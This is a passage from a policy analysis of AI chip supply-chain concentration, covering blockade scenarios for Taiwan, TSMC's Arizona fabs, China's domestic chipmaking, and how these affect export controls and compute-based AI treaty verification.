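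The supply chain would be as concentrated as before, but the production records a regulator needs would be in Beijing. Concentration lets whoever controls the producer govern the chips, and that might not be the United States or an international body.

A captured TSMC would still need ASML's machines, American and British designs, and Japanese chemicals, which the allies could refuse to supply. Collins and Erickson argue that a refusal would destroy both sides' economies and that Beijing could use chip deliveries to divide the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. They may be too pessimistic, but there is little experience to judge by. The Dutch government has accepted restrictions that cost ASML sales in China, but it has never had to accept any that would cut off its own country's supply of advanced chips.

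It is also unclear whether China wants the fabs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from September 2026, Beijing's wish for unification long predates the AI boom and doesn't depend on economic gain. Chinese regulators were also considering banning local companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for advanced chips. A government that planned to seize TSMC would have little reason to end its companies' reliance on it. This makes a war to seize the fabs less likely, but it also means China would lose less if a war fought for other reasons destroyed them.

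### An illustration: tracking when the factories stop

An example with invented numbers shows what happens to production tracking. Suppose the world has 100 AI chips in use and governments have lost track of 5. Each year, owners retire 10% of the tracked chips and 10% of the untracked ones. Factories add 100 new chips a year, all tracked, and 90 of these come from Taiwan.

| After one year | Chips in use | Untracked chips | Untracked share |
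|---|---|---|---|
| Normal production | 90 + 100 = 190 | 4.5 | 2.4% |
| Taiwan's output stops | 90 + 10 = 100 | 4.5 | 4.5% |
| All output stops | 90 | 4.5 | 5.0% |

In a normal year, so many tracked chips arrive that the untracked share halves even if nobody finds a missing chip. The real stock grew even faster in 2025 than in this example. When Taiwan's output stops, hardly any new chips arrive, so the untracked share barely falls. Inspectors have little left to count at the factories, and governments have to look for chips in the data centres where they are running. That search would start from a worse position than the example assumes, because smaller companies and unknown owners held about 17% of the chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count.

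The number of untracked chips also matters, and it is a better guide than their share to the danger of a secret training run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that enough untracked chips for one big unmonitored training run could undermine restrictions on AI, even if most chips were easy to find. All three rows of the table have the same 4.5 untracked chips. If 1% of new chips also slipped out of the tracking system, a normal year would end with 5.5 untracked chips and a year without Taiwan with 4.6. The normal year would have more untracked chips, even though they would be a smaller share of the total (2.9% against 4.6%).

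### Whether scarcity would help governments

A halt in chip production could plausibly make AI easier to govern. Nobody could quickly replace the chips they had, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett notes. Five American companies own most of it. The United States could give those companies orders about training runs without help from Taiwan or the Netherlands.

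AI development would probably slow as well, giving governments more time. Training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make it 3 to 60 times more effective each year, so effective compute grows 12- to 240-fold a year. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving as before, this growth would fall to between 3- and 60-fold. The estimate is rough, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms. Companies could also move chips from serving customers to training, which would keep the largest training runs growing for a while.

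The case against is mostly about war. Barnett argues that a military conflict between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy infeasible, leaving no chance for talks on inspecting each other's data centres. Either side might also push AI development harder in the belief that better AI would win the war, and although both countries would have fewer chips, they would be unable to agree to stop racing.

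War would also make AI chips harder to inspect. Large, well-known data centres are easy to inspect but also easy to hit. According to Epoch AI, Iran attacked Oracle and Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf during the 2026 war and threatened Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI. Owners who expect missiles have good reason to split up their clusters and hide the pieces, and governments might move chips into military sites that foreign inspectors could not enter.

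Emergency production would make AI chips harder to control even after the war, because the extra fabs would remain. Governments cut off from Taiwan would want new fabs as fast as possible, and few would delay one to negotiate inspection rights. Barnett recommends allowing chipmaking equipment to spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification system, but a long shortage would push governments to let it spread more widely.

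The consequences therefore depend heavily on why the factories stop. An earthquake would make chips scarce without setting the United States and China against each other, so they could still negotiate. A war would strengthen each government's control over the data centres on its own territory and wreck the prospects of an agreement between the two countries.

### Who would lose more

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a Chinese invasion would hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI. The West has the better supply of AI chips but gets them from Taiwan, while China has invested heavily in making its own. An invasion could reverse the West's lead and perhaps leave China the single dominant power. American dependence on Taiwan has if anything deepened since. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners there, and OpenAI turned to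 TSMC to make its first in-house chip, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Some people who forecast AI progress are less sure that China would gain an advantage. China also relies on chips made in Taiwan, and a war would almost certainly end American chip sales to China and bring a harder crackdown on smuggling. The United States would keep the chips it already had, along with whatever TSMC's Arizona plant and Intel could make. On this view, the balance would depend on how fast American chip production grew compared with China's.

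The United States has about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 and China has 10%, which gives the United States considerable protection against a loss of supply. If the United States received no new chips and both countries retired 10% of their stock each year, China would have to add about 1.7 times its present stock every year to catch up in three years. A short war or blockade would therefore be unlikely to reverse the lead, but a five-year outage might. Hendrycks and his co-authors' argument is strongest if China captures working fabs, because China would then gain the supply the United States had lost.

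The same forecasters argue that Beijing has older reasons for wanting Taiwan, so war could come before AI transforms the economy or before either government treats it as decisive. Many scenarios instead assume that any war over the island would be about AI. The forecasters' argument weakens as AI advances, because less time remains for an unrelated war to come first. If war did come that early, chips might matter little in the peace talks. American negotiators who saw AI chips mainly as an export business could agree to relax export controls, or give China access to TSMC's technology, in exchange for concessions they valued more.

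## What new chip factories in the United States and China would change

The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwan by moving chip production home (reshoring), while China is building a supply chain that American officials cannot cut off (decoupling). Reshoring gives TSMC, which already dominates chipmaking, a new location in Arizona. Decoupling is a much bigger problem for anyone hoping to govern AI through its hardware, because different companies would make the chips under a different government.

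### What TSMC has built in Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix for an advanced factory in 2020 and planned to spend $12 billion. The plan has since grown to $265 billion, according to TSMC. The company raised a $65 billion commitment by $100 billion in March 2025 and by another $100 billion in July 2026, according to the American standards agency NIST. The federal government awarded $6.6 billion in direct funding for the first three factories.

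On 4 December 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, broke ground on the fifth phase beside President Trump and announced $100 billion of additional investment. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reported this as new money, and Trump put the total investment at $365 billion. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the July pledge and that the total was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House stood by $365 billion. TSMC's figure is safer because TSMC would be spending the money.

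Even $265 billion is more than four times what TSMC expects to invest worldwide in 2026. Wei told analysts on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the timing would depend on the market.

Only one of TSMC's Arizona fabs is in production. It has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and its yields (the share of chips that work) are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. TSMC has finished the building for a second fab and is installing equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. 张 reports that TSMC now expects production there in the third quarter of 2027, while an older NIST schedule gave 2028. The third fab should start receiving equipment in September 2027, and TSMC had begun preparing the site of the fourth by July 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's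 Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

Arizona will therefore stay behind Taiwan for some time. TSMC already earned 3% of its wafer revenue from 2-nanometre chips in the second quarter of 2026, and it plans volume production of the following node, A14, in 2028. Current AI chips don't use the newest nodes, so the delay matters less for them. The first Arizona fab can make processors of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but Rubin processors can't be made in Arizona until the second fab is running.

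Packaging is further behind than fabrication. TSMC has started building an advanced packaging plant in Arizona and aims to offer CoWoS packaging there before 2029, according to an April Reuters report by Nellis and Cherney. Until then, AI processors made in Phoenix that need TSMC's packaging have to cross the Pacific to be finished.

About 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will be in Arizona once the company completes all its announced fabs, according to the City of Phoenix. This forecast is the most prominent figure for the American share of production, but it has no date and leaves out the nodes that most AI chips use now. The present American share of finished AI chips must be far smaller, because TSMC has one 4-nanometre fab running in the United States and no packaging plant open there.

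TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it plans 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad, according to 张. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten fabs and two packaging plants for the Phoenix site, so several of these will presumably be built later.

### What reshoring spreads out

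Suppose, hypothetically, that one foundry company makes every advanced AI processor and shifts its production from 92% in Taiwan and 8% in the United States to 70% and 30%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) falls from 92² + 8² = 8,528 to 70² + 30² = 5,800 when calculated by country. It stays at 100² = 10,000 when calculated by firm, because the same company still makes every processor.

| Illustrative measure | Before | After |
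|---|---|---|
| HHI by country | 8,528 | 5,800 |
| HHI by firm | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Processors still made if Taiwan's fabs stop | 8% | 30% |
| Finished chips still made if all packaging is in Taiwan | 0% | 0% |

For judging the effect of a blockade, the number of processors that could still be produced is more useful than the index, and that number nearly quadruples. But a chip has to pass through every production step, so the step with the least remaining capacity limits output. If Arizona made 30% of the processors but could package only 10%, a blockade would leave 10%, plus whatever other companies could package.

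Building TSMC fabs in Arizona does not reduce the fabs' need for ASML's EUV machines or their customers' need for memory, which comes mostly from South Korean firms. But the January 2026 trade deal between the United States and Taiwan is meant to bring over some other suppliers. According to NIST, it provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to attract other parts of the supply chain.

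If total output tripled from 100 units to 300 while Taiwan's share fell from 92% to 70%, Taiwan's production would rise from 92 units to 210. A blockade would then remove a smaller share of the world's chips but more than twice as many as before.

TSMC wants to remain the manufacturer wherever the fabs are. It has discussed using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, but Wei insisted that TSMC operate any shared plant, as 张 reports. TSMC can also afford to build abroad. It expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin, which reached 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, by two to four percentage points. If the United States had relied on Intel to bring production home and Intel had succeeded, chip production would have become less concentrated by firm as well as by country.

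### Fabs under American law

American export controls already cover TSMC's advanced chips wherever it makes them, so fabs in Arizona add limited legal power. Their main advantage is that American officials can inspect a plant in Phoenix and demand its records without help from Taipei, and could still do so if China captured the fabs in Taiwan. Beijing would then control a large part of the supply, rather than the near-monopoly it would have without the Arizona fabs.

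American chip factories would do little to stop smuggling. The servers in the Taiwanese prosecutions were diverted after they were sold, and a server with an American-made processor can be smuggled through Japan or Indonesia just as easily.

More fabs would also give inspectors more places to watch, but this seems a minor problem. Proposals for an AI treaty assume fewer than 20 fabs, and ten more under the same operator would still be manageable. Fabs in Arizona might even simplify an agreement between the United States and China, because foreign inspectors could count chips in Phoenix without either government having to settle who may sign for Taiwan.

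The larger drawback is that Taiwan would lose some of its influence over how the United States uses its controls. American officials currently rely on Taiwanese customs officers and courts, so Taipei can bargain over the rules or enforce them slowly. As production moves to Arizona, the United States will need Taiwan's help for a smaller share of chips. The Netherlands and South Korea would keep their influence, at least while nobody else can supply EUV machines or enough memory. Buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil already depend on American licences for chips and would increasingly depend on American factories too.

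### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea of a "silicon shield" in 2000. The argument is that Taiwan's chip industry protects it because China would hesitate to start a war that cut off its own chips, and because the United States would have a strong economic reason to intervene. If the argument is right, each fab that opens in Arizona slightly weakens that protection.

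Both parts of the argument have critics. China might accept losing the fabs, since its claim to Taiwan doesn't rest on economic gain. A Chinese ban on using foreign foundries would reduce that loss, weakening the shield even if TSMC never built anything in Arizona.

American dependence on Taiwan's chips could also lead to concessions to China instead of intervention. In the porous blockade that Collins and Erickson describe, a secure supply at home would make it easier for the American government to resist pressure from TSMC's customers to give way. Reshoring could therefore reduce the American interest in defending Taiwan while making a defence less damaging to the United States, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

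In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, proposed that American factories make half of the chips the United States needs, and suggested that this would leave the United States better able to defend Taiwan. Taiwan's government rejected an even split.

The present plans will probably have a modest effect on Taiwan's "silicon shield". Even if TSMC completes every announced fab, about 70% of its most advanced capacity will remain outside Arizona, presumably most of it in Taiwan, and the newest nodes will start in Taiwan. The United States also had security reasons for supporting Taiwan long before it needed the island's AI chips. The shield would be in much more danger if Arizona alone could make and package enough chips for American companies, but on the current schedule that can't happen before the end of the decade.

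### China's separate supply chain

Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying China chips would encourage it to develop its own supply chain. A Chinese AI company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little commercial reason to choose slower ones from Huawei. If it can't buy from Nvidia, its orders go to Huawei and to SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, and the revenue pays for better products.

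However, China wanted independence in chipmaking before the American controls of October 2022. Its industrial plan *Made in China 2025*, published in 2015, set goals for domestic chipmaking. The controls made that policy more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Loosening the controls may no longer reverse this effect, since few H200 chips reached China in 2026 even after the United States began to license them.

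China's progress differs greatly between steps.

| Step | Chinese position | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry revenue, all types of chip, second quarter of 2026 | SMIC: 5.4% | TSMC: 72.5% |
| EUV lithography, late 2025 | A prototype that had not made a working chip | ASML sells production machines |
| High-bandwidth memory, second quarter of 2026 | No Chinese firm among the main makers | Three firms share almost all revenue |
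| AI chips, 2025 | At most 200,000 from Huawei, by an American official estimate | About 10 million H100 equivalents added worldwide |

Much of SMIC's revenue comes from older kinds of chip. It has to make its most advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, so it produces 7-nanometre-class processors with older ultraviolet machines by exposing the same layer several times. This method can produce useful AI chips, but the extra steps raise the cost and create more chances for defects, so each wafer yields fewer good chips.

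Press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that could generate the necessary light. The government reportedly wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype is still far from a machine that can run continuously in a factory, but it suggests that ASML's monopoly may not last indefinitely.

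Memory may be the tighter limit in the meantime. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 7 million stacks Samsung shipped to China in December 2024 would supply about 875,000 of these chips if Huawei received them all. Once Chinese companies exhaust their stockpiles, they will need smuggled or domestic memory. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next generation of chips would use its own HBM.

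In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave Congress the estimate of 200,000 Huawei chips. Even if each chip had matched an H100, together they would have supplied only about 2% of the computing power that the world added that year. His estimate may have been too low, because Huawei also had a stock of processors that TSMC had made for it through an intermediary, but four times as many chips would still have supplied only about 8%. Epoch AI's data also indicate that Chinese chips supply a small share, since China's 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 includes foreign chips. Chinese output has probably grown since 2025, though from a low base.

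### Will the concentration last?

Belfield argued in 2025 that the supply chain would stay concentrated. The Chinese figures mostly support this for the world market, and so do TSMC's timetables. Wei told analysts that TSMC, which leads the market and has full access to ASML's machines, now needs five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. Ansari expects the concentration to last roughly five to eight years.

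Concentration in the world market is a poor guide to whether export controls work. Suppose a Chinese foundry captured 10% of a market in which TSMC had previously made everything. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) by firm would fall only from 10,000 to 90² + 10² = 8,200, which is still extremely concentrated. Yet US export controls could no longer stop China, their target, from obtaining as many chips as the Chinese foundry could make.

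That amount doesn't have to be large. Suppose Huawei's 200,000 chips could each perform 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days. Together they would perform

200,000 × 8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is more than 500 times the 10²⁴ limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Connecting so many chips would be difficult, and China would have none of that year's output left for other uses. Still, a country far behind in total compute can make enough chips for a dangerous training run. Export controls can keep China behind the United States in how much AI it can train and run, but they can't keep it below a fixed level of capability once its own factories reach this scale.

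Decoupling would weaken an international treaty less than it would weaken export controls, because inspectors could count processors at SMIC's fabs just as they would at TSMC's. But they would need China's agreement, whereas the United States can restrict TSMC's sales to China without it. Decoupling would also give China more bargaining power over any treaty, since China could leave the treaty and keep making chips.

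### Restricting the machines

Barnett wants governments to preserve the present concentration of chip production by restricting the spread of chipmaking equipment. Equipment sales are a more lasting concern than chip sales because each machine adds to chip production for years. Equipment is also easier to track than chips, since a lithography machine is enormous and needs spare parts and visits from engineers.

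Barnett's test is whether a place is likely to comply with future verification. If governments applied it consistently, it would cover the United States as well as its rivals. TSMC plans to install large amounts of advanced equipment in Phoenix, and it isn't clear that a future American government would admit foreign inspectors.

The main objection is that restrictions on equipment encourage decoupling, just as restrictions on chips do. A Chinese fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to test an unproven domestic machine. Restrictions give Chinese toolmakers customers, without which they would improve slowly. They also reduce foreign influence over time, because fabs that switch to Chinese machines are no longer vulnerable to a halt in ASML's parts and service.

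A possible compromise is to sell China finished chips but not the machines used to make them, so that Chinese chipmakers face foreign competition without the best tools. But Beijing can protect its chipmakers by discouraging purchases from abroad, as it appears to have done with the H200. The compromise would also immediately give Chinese developers more compute, which the export controls were supposed to prevent.

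EUV is the best available test of the objection. The Dutch government has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019. If Chinese EUV machines begin making chips between 2028 and 2030, the restriction will have delayed China's use of the technology by about a decade, even with the extra effort it provoked. The objection is stronger for simpler equipment, where Chinese firms have less to learn and could replace foreign suppliers sooner. Barnett's proposal therefore looks most promising for the few machines that are hardest to copy, and even there it would allow limited time to negotiate inspections.
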